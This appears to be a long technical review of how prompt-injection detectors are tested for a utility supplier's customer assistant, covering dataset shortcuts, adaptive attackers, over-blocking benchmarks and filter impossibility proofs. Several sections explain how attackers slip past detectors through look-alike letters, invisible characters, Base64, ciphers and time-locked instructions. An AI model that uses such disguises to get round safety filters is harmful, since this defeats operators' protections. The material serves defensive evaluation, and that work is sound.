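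Biswas set thresholds for three detectors on one collection of typed prompts, then kept those thresholds, as an operator might, when testing on other data, including attacks hidden in documents. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1 to 97 per cent, depending on the detector and the data.

Lowering the threshold a little would not have helped much. Where there were enough misses to measure, the missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less, so the detectors had rated them almost certainly harmless.

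Developers often check whether a detector's scores are calibrated, but this can hide missed attacks. In a calibrated detector, scores match the share of prompts that are attacks, so about 20 per cent of prompts with a score of 0.20 are attacks, for example. One set in Biswas's study had 60 attacks among 838 documents. Even if a detector gave every attack a score of zero, those errors would add at most 60/838, or 0.07, to its average calibration error. Prompt Guard 2 had a low error of 0.06 on the whole set, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Fifty missed attacks in a million prompts would change the average too little to notice.

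### 130 errors in 40,086 prompts

A detector can also score well because its test is easy. In *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers*, Shaheer, Hamid and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on prompts from the HackAPrompt competition. One of them, an LSTM (a neural network that processes a text word by word), missed 102 of 20,043 attacks and raised false alarms on 28 of 20,043 harmless texts. Its recall was 99.5 per cent and its false-positive rate was 0.14 per cent.

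If those rates held on the supplier's website, the LSTM would catch 995 of the 1,000 attacks in a million prompts and raise about 1,400 false alarms, but there is little reason to expect them to hold there.

The harmless texts were sentences from Wikipedia articles, taken from a reading-comprehension dataset, and none was a prompt typed by a user. The classifiers had to distinguish competition players' commands from encyclopedia sentences, which is possible without learning what makes a prompt an attack. Naive Bayes, a simple method that weighs each word separately, made only 301 errors, so vocabulary alone was evidently enough to separate nearly all the examples.

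To avoid an obvious shortcut, Shaheer and colleagues replaced "PWNED", the word players tried to make the model print, with random strings of letters and digits. But Wikipedia sentences rarely contain random strings either, so the replacement may have created another shortcut.

They then split the combined data at random, using 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing. They had removed exact duplicates, but HackAPrompt players often submitted many small variations of one idea, so some variations of an attack probably ended up in the training set and others in the test set.

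Prompts from the supplier's customers would be a much harder test. A customer who writes "explain this charge" is giving an instruction, and almost every instruction in the training data was an attack. The paper proposes banning users if most of their prompts are instructions rather than data, which might make some sense in the single-purpose applications its classifiers are meant for, such as translation. The researchers acknowledge that they did not consider chatbots, that their attacks came from only eight types of task, and that future work should use more natural harmless prompts.

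### Leaving out a whole dataset

Cross-validation is the usual safeguard against lucky results. Le and colleagues used it to test combinations of judges, with each fifth of the data serving once as the test set. It doesn't guard against shortcuts based on which dataset a prompt came from when the tester has shuffled several datasets together, because every fifth then contains prompts from all of them.

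Fomin instead used leave-one-dataset-out testing. With 17 datasets, this means training 17 detectors, each on 16 datasets, and testing each detector on the one left out. When the Enron emails are left out, the detector can't learn to recognise them by their signatures, so the signatures can't raise its score.

Fomin tested probes on four language models in both ways.

| Model | ROC area, cross-validation | ROC area, unseen datasets | Reported gap (points) |
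|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The areas for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, slightly more than the paper reports. For Llama, the area fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 on unseen datasets, which means that a harmless prompt scored higher than an attack in 88 of every 1,000 pairs, up from 4.

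Results for individual datasets varied widely. This table shows two accuracy scores for the Llama probe on each dataset. One is its accuracy on the official test prompts after training on other prompts from that dataset, and the other is its accuracy when the dataset was left out of training.

| Dataset | Contents | Seen in training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | jailbreaks, override attempts and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
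| Mosscap | prompts from the password game | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | overrides, political provocation and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The Enron result is the most worrying for the supplier. The emails are all harmless, so every error is a false alarm, and the false-positive rate rose from 0.8 to 17.4 per cent. Customers' messages would also be new to the probe, and nobody could tell from the cross-validation score whether they would cause as many false alarms.

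### How easily a classifier can name the dataset

To test whether datasets have recognisable styles, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6 per cent of the time using features that another program had extracted from the Llama model's activations, and 89.1 per cent using the raw activations. Guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6 per cent of the time.

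Average accuracy on five datasets with a reasonable mix of both labels fell by 12.5 points when Fomin left them out of training. Single-label datasets, where the dataset's name reveals the label, therefore don't explain the whole gap.

Fomin then looked for individual features that worked as shortcuts, by checking how much of a feature's weight remained after each dataset was left out:

retention = lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

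Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 kept less than half their weight when a single dataset was missing. One kept only 3 per cent, so its usefulness depended almost entirely on that dataset. A stricter or looser definition of a shortcut gives between 7 and 28 features instead of 14. Removing the 14 features changed the area by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried similar information, so Fomin doesn't claim that those shortcuts cause the gap.

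Seven standard remedies made little difference:

| Remedy | Change on unseen datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the probe for using information that identifies the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 patterns in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give them somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the types of attack | −0.8 |
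| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Switch off 22 features identified as shortcuts (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing 16 random patterns had almost no effect, so the second remedy must have failed because the patterns that identify a dataset also contain some information about attacks. This is plausible for Mosscap, where talk of passwords is a mark of the game but also evidence that someone wants a secret. A developer who removes that signal to hide the dataset's identity also loses some ability to detect attacks.

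The study has limits, most of which Fomin states. The search for good settings for each remedy was not exhaustive. If several datasets were made with similar methods, leaving one out is too easy a test, and if none resembles an operator's traffic, the result could be too high or too low for that traffic. The area under the curve on unseen datasets combines scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match, and that could account for part of the gap. The method also requires training a new detector for each left-out dataset, which takes minutes with a probe but could take too much compute with a large fine-tuned model.

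*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a less demanding approach, permanently keeping a few datasets out of training. One of its test sets combines injections with benign lookalikes, and another is a larger balanced set without deliberate lookalikes. Reporting the two results separately prevents a good score on easy harmless prompts from hiding a bad one on lookalikes.

A developer who downloads a finished detector can't retrain it with one dataset left out, but can check whether the test prompts were in its training data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* made this check on PIGuard, the encoder that led the BELLS-O injection test. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, PIGuard caught 95.1 per cent of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1 per cent in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks in the output of software tools.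 Its published training data contained 1,116 inputs from BIPIA but none of the attacks used in the final test, so learning BIPIA's format was apparently enough to produce the high score.

The same study compared how 15 detectors ranked on the two benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.01. These attacks were all hidden in data, so the numbers don't apply to prompts that customers type, but the same check is worth making before the supplier trusts any benchmark score.

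### Twenty tries

Even a recall figure from well-chosen data describes attacks that somebody sent once. A user whom the detector blocks can send something else. If each of 20 tries has a separate 5 per cent chance of passing a detector with 95 per cent recall, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

| Recall | At least one of 20 tries passes | At least one of 100 tries passes |
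|---|---|---|
| 95% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 10% |

If a detector has 95 per cent recall and one in four of the attacks it misses works, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent, which is doubtful. Most detectors give identical prompts the same score, so sending one prompt 20 times is no better than sending it once. Small variations of a blocked prompt will also tend to get similar scores, so 64 per cent is too high an estimate of the chance that someone who keeps trying versions of one idea will get a prompt past the detector.

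A detector's miss rate may understate the chance that an attacker who changes approach will get past it. Suppose there are 20 equally common styles of attack, and a detector catches every example of 19 styles and none of the last. Its recall is 95 per cent. An attacker who picks one style at random and sticks to it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, however many times they try, while one who tries each style once is certain to pass. Recall is the same in both cases, so a tester would also need to know which attacks the detector misses and how attackers move between styles.

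### Attackers who respond to the detector

An adaptive attacker learns from each result, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Fixed test sets can't measure this because their prompts were written without feedback from the detector being tested. A defence can score well on such a set simply because it handles attacks that were already public when it was built.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection vulnerable to adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, reports a similar weakness in defences for software agents. Defences including PIGuard let few fixed attacks succeed, but up to 50 per cent succeeded when the attacker could observe the outcome and revise the attack. Fomin points out that leave-one-dataset-out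 testing doesn't show how a detector handles such attacks, because the held-out dataset is also a fixed collection.

The alternative is to let people attack the defence and count how often they succeed. Pfister and colleagues built the Gandalf game partly for this purpose. Their evaluation method, D-SEC, also accounts for how much a defence interferes with ordinary use, since a detector that blocked every prompt would stop every attack but be useless. In their experiments, restricting an application to a narrow subject, combining several defences and using adaptive defences each improved the balance between security and usefulness.

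The supplier could run a small version of this test before launch. It could ask a few staff to try to obtain a dummy discount limit, record how many tries each needed, and run the same detector at the same threshold on a sample of genuine customer prompts. The number of tries would depend on the staff's skill and patience, so a bad result would be stronger evidence than a good one.

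## Encoded and disguised prompts

A detector scores the characters in a prompt, and a user can change many of them without changing how the assistant's model interprets it. Researchers call this obfuscation. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, attributes this weakness to a gap between what defences inspect and what the model can understand. Detectors often handle only plain, mostly English text, while the model may also understand text that is encoded, misspelled or in another language.

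### How a detector and a model read the same word

Unicode assigns each character a number, and the Latin "a" and Cyrillic "а" have different numbers although they look the same on screen. Suppose a detector's vocabulary has a single token for "tariff". If someone types the word with the Cyrillic letter, the software finds no match and might split it into "t", "а" and "riff". An invisible character in the middle of the word would break it up too. A word-weight model has no weight for these pieces, and they probably appeared too rarely in an encoder's training data for it to connect them with bills and prices.

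The assistant's model also receives unusual tokens, but it can often work out the word because it is usually far larger than the detector and its developers trained it on much more text, including typing errors and mixed alphabets.

Encoding also creates the gap. Base64, a common way to write data as letters, digits and a few symbols, turns "tariff" into "dGFyaWZm". The detector and the model might split this string into the same tokens, but only the model has learned to decode it. In the BELLS tests, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard failed on simple encodings. Base64 also makes a text about a third longer, so a detector that processes 512 tokens at a time covers less of the message in each segment.

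### Four levels of disguise

| Level | What the user changes | What "tariff" might become | What the detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Single letters, through look-alikes, digits, spaces or invisible characters | t4riff | A clean-up step that restores the usual letters |
| Reversible encoding | The whole text, by a rule that someone can undo | dGFyaWZm | A decoder for that rule |
| Language | The language of the request | tariffa (Italian) | Training in that language, or a translation |
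| Format | The structure around the text | {"word": "tariff"} | Training on text in that structure |

All four forms have legitimate uses. The supplier has customers who write in Italian, and its outside developers paste in encoded strings and structured data every day. A detector that treated every unusual form as an attack would block both groups.

### Unread, or read and passed

A detector may miss a disguised attack because it failed to recover the prompt's meaning, or because it recovered the meaning but misclassified the prompt. More training on classification could fix the second problem but not the first, because the detector would still be classifying prompts whose meaning it hadn't recovered.

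Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart in Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion), both safety models. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a linear probe on each safety model's activations to separate 100 harmful requests from 100 harmless ones on the same topics, all in plain text.
2. They applied the probe, unchanged, to the same requests under 19 disguises.
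3. They compared the probe's result for each harmful request with the safety model's own verdict.

If the probe recognised a disguised request as harmful and the safety model answered "safe", they counted the request as read and passed.

After Zhang and colleagues controlled for the length of requests and for whether the probe had seen them in training, the probe's readings held up for only three of the 19 disguises on Llama Guard and four on WildGuard. A further check removed one of WildGuard's four. Without these controls, the readings had passed an ordinary significance test for 17 disguises on Llama Guard and 12 on WildGuard, but many were false. The harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and the probe could partly tell them apart that way. On one simple cipher, Llama Guard appeared to have decoded and passed 77 of 100 attacks, although the model it was built from could not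 decode that cipher at all.

The clearest remaining case was text with invisible characters between the letters, where Llama Guard read but did not block about 8 of 100 attacks, and WildGuard about 7. Neither blocked more than 2 of 100 attacks written in true ciphers, but the probe couldn't establish whether they had read the text, so the reason for those misses is unknown.

The same disguise can affect two safety models very differently. In one test, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width letters (wide versions of Latin letters for use alongside East Asian scripts), while WildGuard blocked none.

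Zhang and colleagues also tested whether safety models flag a prompt just because it looks encoded. They found little sign of this, though they controlled this part of the measurement less strictly. They needed harmless prompts for the test because blocking a harmful request doesn't by itself show that a model has read it. WildGuard, for example, blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests written with extra accent-like marks, but it also blocked 45 of the 100 harmless requests in plain text.

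The probe shows only that the activations contained information about harm, which the safety model may have been unable to use in its verdict. The experiment also covered only two safety models and only English requests.

### Repairing disguised characters

Someone might disguise the word "tariff" by typing it with a Cyrillic "а", a full-width final "f" and an invisible character in the middle. Clean-up software can reverse many such changes before the detector scores the prompt.

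| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| As typed | tа·rifｆ |
| Unicode normalisation replaces the full-width letter | tа·rif**f** |
| A look-alike table replaces the Cyrillic letter | t**a**·riff |
| Removal of invisible characters closes the gap | tariff |

**Unicode normalisation** replaces variants of a character with a standard form. Most clean-up software uses a version called NFKC. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-written text, points out that NFKC leaves the Cyrillic letter unchanged because it is a separate letter. Normalisation can also change the meaning of honest text. For example, it turns "10²" into "102".

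**Look-alike tables** match characters from other alphabets to the Latin letters they resemble. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), also about detecting AI-written text, combined a table of 47 pairs with NFKC and the removal of invisible characters. One detector labelled 98.5 per cent of human writing containing invisible characters as AI-written, but 1.0 per cent after cleaning. For look-alike letters, cleaning restored detection rates to between 86 and 104 per cent of their original levels, so some detectors didn't recover fully.

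A table of look-alike characters misses any that it doesn't list. It can also damage real Cyrillic or Greek text. If a Bulgarian customer writes to the supplier, the software could replace some letters of each word and leave a mix of two alphabets that the detector can't read. The supplier could reduce this damage by changing only words that already mix alphabets.

**Removing invisible characters** closes the gaps they create, but some languages need them. Persian writers use the zero-width non-joiner to keep parts of a word, such as a prefix and a verb, from running together. Removing it adds spelling mistakes to the customer's text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), a study of instructions written in invisible characters, warns that removing all of them could also break Indic scripts and some emoji. It recommends removing only the specific patterns that hidden messages use. The clean-up in *DeBERTa-ConPara*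 instead deletes the whole Unicode category. It also strips accents, which would give the French words "pêche" (peach) and "péché" (sin) the same spelling.

Digits and spaces need further rules. *Baszta* (2026) presents a safety classifier for Polish, with clean-up software that joins spaced-out letters, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into the letters they stand for. On a test with look-alike letters, disguising the text changed 5.5 per cent of the classifier's labels, and none changed after the clean-up. The software does not alter web addresses, email addresses or numbers. The supplier would need that exception, because a rule that replaces 7 with T would turn a customer's "E7" tariff into "ET". *Baszta* describes its test as partly a closed loop, because the researchers wrote both the disguises and the rules that undo them.

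In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of instructions hidden in web content, normalisation increased latency by less than 0.5 per cent. It mainly helped with invisible characters, and it could miss look-alike characters inside blocks of code.

Cleaning disguised characters takes little compute and works well, so a published test on them may measure the cleaning more than the detector. *Attacking Only Half the Data* makes this criticism of earlier results. Testers can avoid the problem by reporting recall with and without cleaning.

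### Which copy the model receives

After cleaning, the application has two versions of the prompt and must choose which one to send to the model. Sending the original keeps the Persian customer's message intact, but the model then reads a different text from the one the detector approved.

That difference matters when a prompt contains a message written in invisible characters. Some Unicode characters correspond to ordinary letters but have no visible form. If the software deletes them only from the detector's copy, the detector receives a harmless prompt while the model still receives the hidden text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* therefore recommends removing such characters before they reach the model. The five models it tested almost never followed the hidden instructions unless they had software tools or decoding hints.

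The supplier could delete from both copies any characters that serve only to hide text, and make riskier repairs, such as replacing Cyrillic letters, only on the detector's copy. It could also score both copies and flag the prompt if either score is too high. This protects against a repair that removes evidence of an attack, but the detector has to run twice and harmless prompts are more likely to be flagged.

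### Decoding and scanning again

Encoded text needs a different treatment because no single letter is wrong. A typical procedure has five steps:

1. The detector scores the prompt as typed.
2. The software searches for parts that fit a known encoding.
3. It decodes them and checks whether the result is readable text.
4. The detector scores that text.
5. The software repeats the search on the decoded text until it finds nothing more or reaches a set limit.

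The search in step 2 can mistake ordinary words for encoded text. Reflex-Guard, the detector that Ahmed and colleagues tested with and without its decoding step, looks for four characters in a row from the Base64 alphabet. Taken literally, that rule also matches the word "bill", which decodes to "n)e". A longer minimum length would prevent most such mistakes but miss short encoded words.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of payments made by AI agents, reports on an input scanner that needed a decoder for some disguises but not others. Without one, the scanner recognised look-alike letters, invisible characters, full-width letters and prose in six languages other than English, but missed Base64 and the encoding used in web addresses, where a space becomes "%20". The researchers didn't test text encoded more than once, but they note that catching it would require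 decoding and scanning at every level.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, measured how much it helps to decode prompts before screening them. They worked with an Australian toll-road company that had built a customer assistant much like the supplier's. Their software checks a prompt for Base64, then for Zulu, which it translates into English. If it finds neither, it tries every shift of a Caesar cipher, which replaces each letter with one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and keeps the result that looks most like English. Llama Guard then scores the text.

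The researchers tested four versions on jailbreaks of ten types, three of which used these disguises. They also fine-tuned Llama Guard to recognise jailbreaks.

| Version | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard alone | 57.7% |
| With decoding | 76.2% |
| With fine-tuning | 91.7% |
| With both | 92.1% |

Decoding added 18.6 points to the original Llama Guard. If it made no difference to the other seven types, the gain on the three disguised types was about 62 points. But it added only 0.4 points to the fine-tuned version, which already blocked most of the attacks. That version may have learned to decode the text, or only to recognise that it was encoded. The 2,000 harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions, so a low false-alarm rate on them wouldn't show whether it also blocks harmless encoded text.

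The procedure also covers only the disguises its developers chose. A plain question in Italian is neither Base64 nor Zulu nor English, so the software would test it as a possible cipher. A broader system could translate every foreign-language prompt, but translation takes time, can lose the wording that identifies an attack, and may involve sending customers' messages to another company. A detector trained in several languages avoids those problems if enough labelled prompts exist in each language.

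In prompt F, the developer's string came from a metering service. If it decodes to a list of readings, the detector can score the list and pass the prompt. If it contains compressed or encrypted data, decoding produces no readable text and the detector has almost nothing to score. The supplier must then decide whether to trust a developer who has good reason to send such strings.

### Training on disguised text

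A developer can add disguised attacks to the detector's training data instead of undoing the disguises. This can teach the detector to recognise a broken-up word directly, without an extra step when a prompt arrives.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* first cleaned text both in training and in use, but found that cleaning the training data removed the disguised examples the detector could learn from. The final version trains on the original text and cleans text only when the detector is in use.

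If every disguised example in the training data is an attack, the detector can learn to treat any invisible character or encoded string as an attack. It would then flag the Persian customer's message and prompt F. To prevent this, the developer should disguise harmless prompts in the same ways and add them to the training data, labeled as harmless.

A detector may also do well on known disguises without handling them reliably. Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, studied prompts that combined look-alike letters, invisible characters and stray punctuation or emoji. Even when detectors scored well, their internal representations of these prompts partly overlapped with those of clean prompts, and larger models did not remove the overlap. Mashaido and Das conclude that a high detection score is not enough evidence of robustness.

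### The PIDS-Bench results

PIDS-Bench includes 405 attacks disguised with look-alike letters, invisible characters, or digits in place of letters. The table compares each detector's recall on these attacks with its recall on all attacks in the main test. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained, recall on all attacks is calculated from their published F1 scores and false-positive rates.

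| Detector | Trained on PIDS-Bench | All test attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word weights | yes | 98% | 97% |
| DistilBERT (small encoder) | yes | 99% | 99% |
| DeBERTa | yes | 99% | 99% |
| DeBERTa-PI | no | 94% | 97% |
| ProtectAI | no | 86% | 91% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | no | 42% | 48% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million) | no | 37% | 32% |

The 99 per cent results are weak evidence that fine-tuned encoders can handle new disguises, because the training data contained the same kinds of disguise. Even the word-weight model caught 97 per cent, although it cannot decode disguised words. It may have learned the altered spellings from training, or found enough other suspicious words in the same prompts.

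Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard have low recall on disguised attacks, but they also miss more than half of all the attacks in the main test, so disguise can't be the main reason for their low recall. Many PIDS-Bench attacks fall outside what these two models are built to detect.

Their small changes are hard to interpret. With 405 prompts, a recall near 40 per cent has a margin of error of about five points, so a fall of five points or a rise of six could largely be chance. The two columns also contain different mixes of attacks. To isolate the effect of a disguise, a tester would have to score each prompt twice, once plain and once disguised.

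The set also has no harmless disguised prompts, so a detector could do well on it by flagging everything with an invisible character, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. DeBERTa-PI's 97 per cent is especially doubtful because the model also flagged 80 per cent of the benchmark's benign lookalikes.

Shire and Kim included harmless text in their structural-shift set. The fine-tuned DeBERTa flagged 72 per cent of the benign lookalikes placed inside JSON, a common format for structured data, compared with 38 per cent of the whole lookalike set in its original form. The format itself seems to make this detector more likely to flag a prompt as an attack, which would be a problem for the supplier's developers.

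### When a prompt contains a program

Better decoders would catch more disguises, but two theoretical papers argue that no filter can catch them all. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out that a user can type a program, or a list of steps that works like one, and ask the model to carry it out. A filter that judges the prompt by its meaning then has to determine what the program would do.

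The argument uses Rice's theorem (1953). If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

The proof starts by assuming that a perfect filter exists. Someone gives it a program that runs a calculation and does something forbidden only if the calculation ends. To judge the program, the filter must determine whether the calculation ends. A filter that could do this for every calculation would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

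The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory and rules out only a filter that never makes a mistake. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real prompts and computers, which are limited. They argue that the difficulty remains in practice, as it does for antivirus software, which also has to predict what unfamiliar programs will do.

They prove a separate result for filters on the model's answers, and this one holds for texts of limited length. It assumes the model can rewrite its answer using any reversible rule the user chooses, and that the filter doesn't know the rule. Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that has to block every text someone could turn back into forbidden content must block everything or nothing.

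That standard is much stricter than any operator would use, since under it even an explanation of an electricity bill could be a coded version of anything. Glukhov and colleagues also state that this result doesn't cover filters on prompts and wouldn't apply to a filter that reads the prompt and the answer together.

### When the filter has less computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter that runs much faster than the model it protects. Most prompt detectors fit this description because operators want them to use little compute. The model behind an assistant may have thousands of times as many parameters as the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model.

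Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of attacks with the following properties:

- The attacks can make the model produce harmful answers.
- An attacker can produce them about as quickly as the harmless prompts.
- No filter that is significantly faster than the model can tell the two apart.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a long series of calculations that extra computers can't shorten. If a harmful instruction is locked inside one, the model has enough time to recover it, but the filter doesn't and so can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

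The theorem depends on three assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. The filter must work without access to the model's internal calculations. And the model must find and solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues construct a model that does this and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they reply that weaknesses in cryptography have seemed contrived before and then caused real losses. In 2016, for example, an attacker used one to steal more than $60 million through programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

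Ball and colleagues show that even much more powerful filters fail if the model and the attacker share a secret key. That case requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, so it is less like the supplier's situation.

### What the two results mean in practice

Both results show that some prompts can defeat a filter, not that such prompts are common. A detector could still catch 95 per cent of the attacks on the supplier's website, most of which come from people who type a command or copy a known trick. The results matter more against skilled attackers, who can search for the prompts that defeat the filter. According to Zhang and colleagues, Fairoze and colleagues (2026) used the difference in computing power to attack filters in real use, so the problem isn't confined to specially constructed models.

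A filter can also block prompts it can't decode, by checking for long strings that aren't words in any language it recognizes. Few of the supplier's customers would send such a string, so this rule would block few legitimate prompts. The supplier could exempt developers who have logged in, which would let prompt F through. Current detectors don't seem to apply such a rule by default, since the two safety models that Zhang and colleagues tested blocked almost no ciphers.

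Refusal works against visibly unreadable text, but not against the attacks in the theorem by Ball and colleagues, which look like ordinary harmless prompts. A filter that refused them would have to refuse ordinary prompts too. Refusing every program would avoid the problem that Glukhov and colleagues describe, but it would make a coding assistant useless.

Another option is to give the filter more information or more time. The assumption about speed no longer covers a judge as capable as the answering model, though such a judge might double the computation needed for each prompt. A probe uses the model's own activations, so neither theorem applies to it, but it may still fail. The probe that Zhang and colleagues used could not reliably find the meaning of enciphered text.

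The application can also check the answer. Ball and colleagues accept that this is easy when harm is easy to recognise, but they prove that it can be impossible when harm is hard to judge, as with a complex business plan that quietly recommends excluding certain customers. The supplier's case is much simpler because a program can search each answer for the 12 per cent limit, however the user disguised the request.

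The user could also ask for an encoded answer, which would hide the limit from that search. But a customer assistant has no reason to answer in a cipher, so the supplier can block any answer that isn't in plain language. The supplier has less control over prompts, because customers will continue to paste in whatever they have.

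## Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Much of what the supplier's customers and staff type looks like an attack and isn't one.

| Kind of lookalike | Example at the supplier | What it shares with attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security teaching | The trainer asks how override attacks work (prompt E) | Vocabulary |
| Quoted attack | An engineer pastes in a suspicious message and asks what its sender wanted | The full text of an attack |
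| Role-play | The trainer asks the assistant to play an angry customer | An order to take on a persona |
| Work instruction | A customer says to ignore the first meter reading and use the second | Commands, and words such as "ignore" |
| Question about the rules | A customer asks what the assistant isn't allowed to discuss | Interest in the system prompt |
| Encoded data | A developer pastes in a string from the metering service (prompt F) | Unreadable text |

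Work instructions are probably the most common type, because people normally use an assistant by giving it orders. Quoted attacks may be the hardest to classify. The engineer's prompt contains a complete attack and is harmless only because of the sentence around it, which an attacker could also write.

People who build defences also send harmless prompts that look like attacks. One of the eight prompt families that Shire and Kim wrote for PIDS-Bench is about designing safeguards, so it covers a developer who wants help writing a system prompt that resists manipulation.

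### A block and a refusal

If the model declines to answer prompt E, the trainer can reply that she is preparing a staff course. The model receives her reply together with the earlier exchange and may then help.

If a detector blocks prompt E, she gets no such chance to explain and probably sees a fixed message. If she sends her explanation separately, the detector scores it without the original question. If she adds it to the question, she may have to use more words like "attack", which could raise the score. The supplier also has a reason not to tell her which words caused the block, because attackers could use that information.

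However, a user who can talk a model out of a mistaken refusal can sometimes talk it out of a correct one. An operator may prefer a detector because attackers can't argue with it, but the trainer can't argue with it either.

### NotInject and its trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test of over-blocking called NotInject. It contains 339 harmless prompts full of "trigger words", which are words that appear much more often in attacks than in ordinary prompts. They made it in four steps:

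1. They ranked words by frequency in a set of attacks and in a set of harmless prompts, then subtracted the first rank from the second. If "ignore" were the 40th most common word in attacks and the 3,000th in harmless prompts, the difference would be 2,960, which marks it as a likely trigger word.
2. GPT-4o-mini and three people with security expertise removed words that had nothing to do with attacks.
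3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 113 harmless prompts with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. They include everyday questions, programming, fiction and some prompts in other languages.
4. The model and human reviewers checked that the results were harmless.

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, first called InjecGuard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the work under the detector's present name in *PIGuard*. Mozilla AI's software documentation page *InjecGuard* describes PIGuard as the maintained successor, so the InjecGuard that Jacob and colleagues tested was an earlier release of the same detector.

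The counts in the first column follow from the accuracy figures in the 2024 paper.

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged (of 339) | Other harmless prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (first version) | 336 | 73% | 97% |
| deepset's detector | 321 | 66% | 92% |
| Fmops | 320 | 65% | 94% |
| ProtectAI | 147 | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 45 | 9% | 79% |
| PIGuard | 43 | 14% | 77% |
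| Lakera Guard | 42 | 9% | 53% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 5% | 28% |

Li and Liu attribute these false positives to a shortcut that detectors learn in training. Because "ignore" appears mostly in attacks in the training data, a detector learns to classify a prompt as an attack based on that word alone. They looked at attention weights, which describe how strongly an encoder draws on each token, for a question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI's detector put an extremely high weight on "ignore" and classified the question as an injection, while PIGuard spread its attention over the whole sentence and classified it as harmless.

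The table supports this explanation for ProtectAI, which flagged 43 per cent of NotInject but only 14 per cent of other harmless prompts. The support is weaker for the first three detectors, which flagged about two thirds or more of the other harmless prompts as well, so trigger words can't be their only problem. Jacob and colleagues found that Prompt Guard flagged only 2.9 per cent of harmless inputs, a far lower rate than in the table, perhaps because they counted only its "jailbreak" score.

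Safety models do much better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma and the paper's own safety model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of the 339 prompts. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the prompts with one trigger word and 3.5 per cent of those with three. Granite, another safety model, flagged 1.8 and 10.6 per cent respectively. But safety models are designed to detect harmful content, and the word "ignore" alone does not make a sentence harmful. Llama Guard 3 flagged one NotInject prompt but also missed nearly three quarters of the attacks.

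### How PIGuard reduces over-blocking

Li and Liu first trained an encoder on about 61,000 harmless prompts and 15,700 attacks. Then they looked for its shortcuts:

1. They fed the detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged revealed a bias.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless prompts that used one, two or three of those tokens.
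3. They added these prompts to the training data and trained the detector again from the beginning.

| Version of the detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic training data | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra examples in formats such as JSON and email | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| With the 435 examples and the 1,000 harmless prompts | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| With the 435 examples and a standard remedy for shortcuts | 13.3% | 65.5% |

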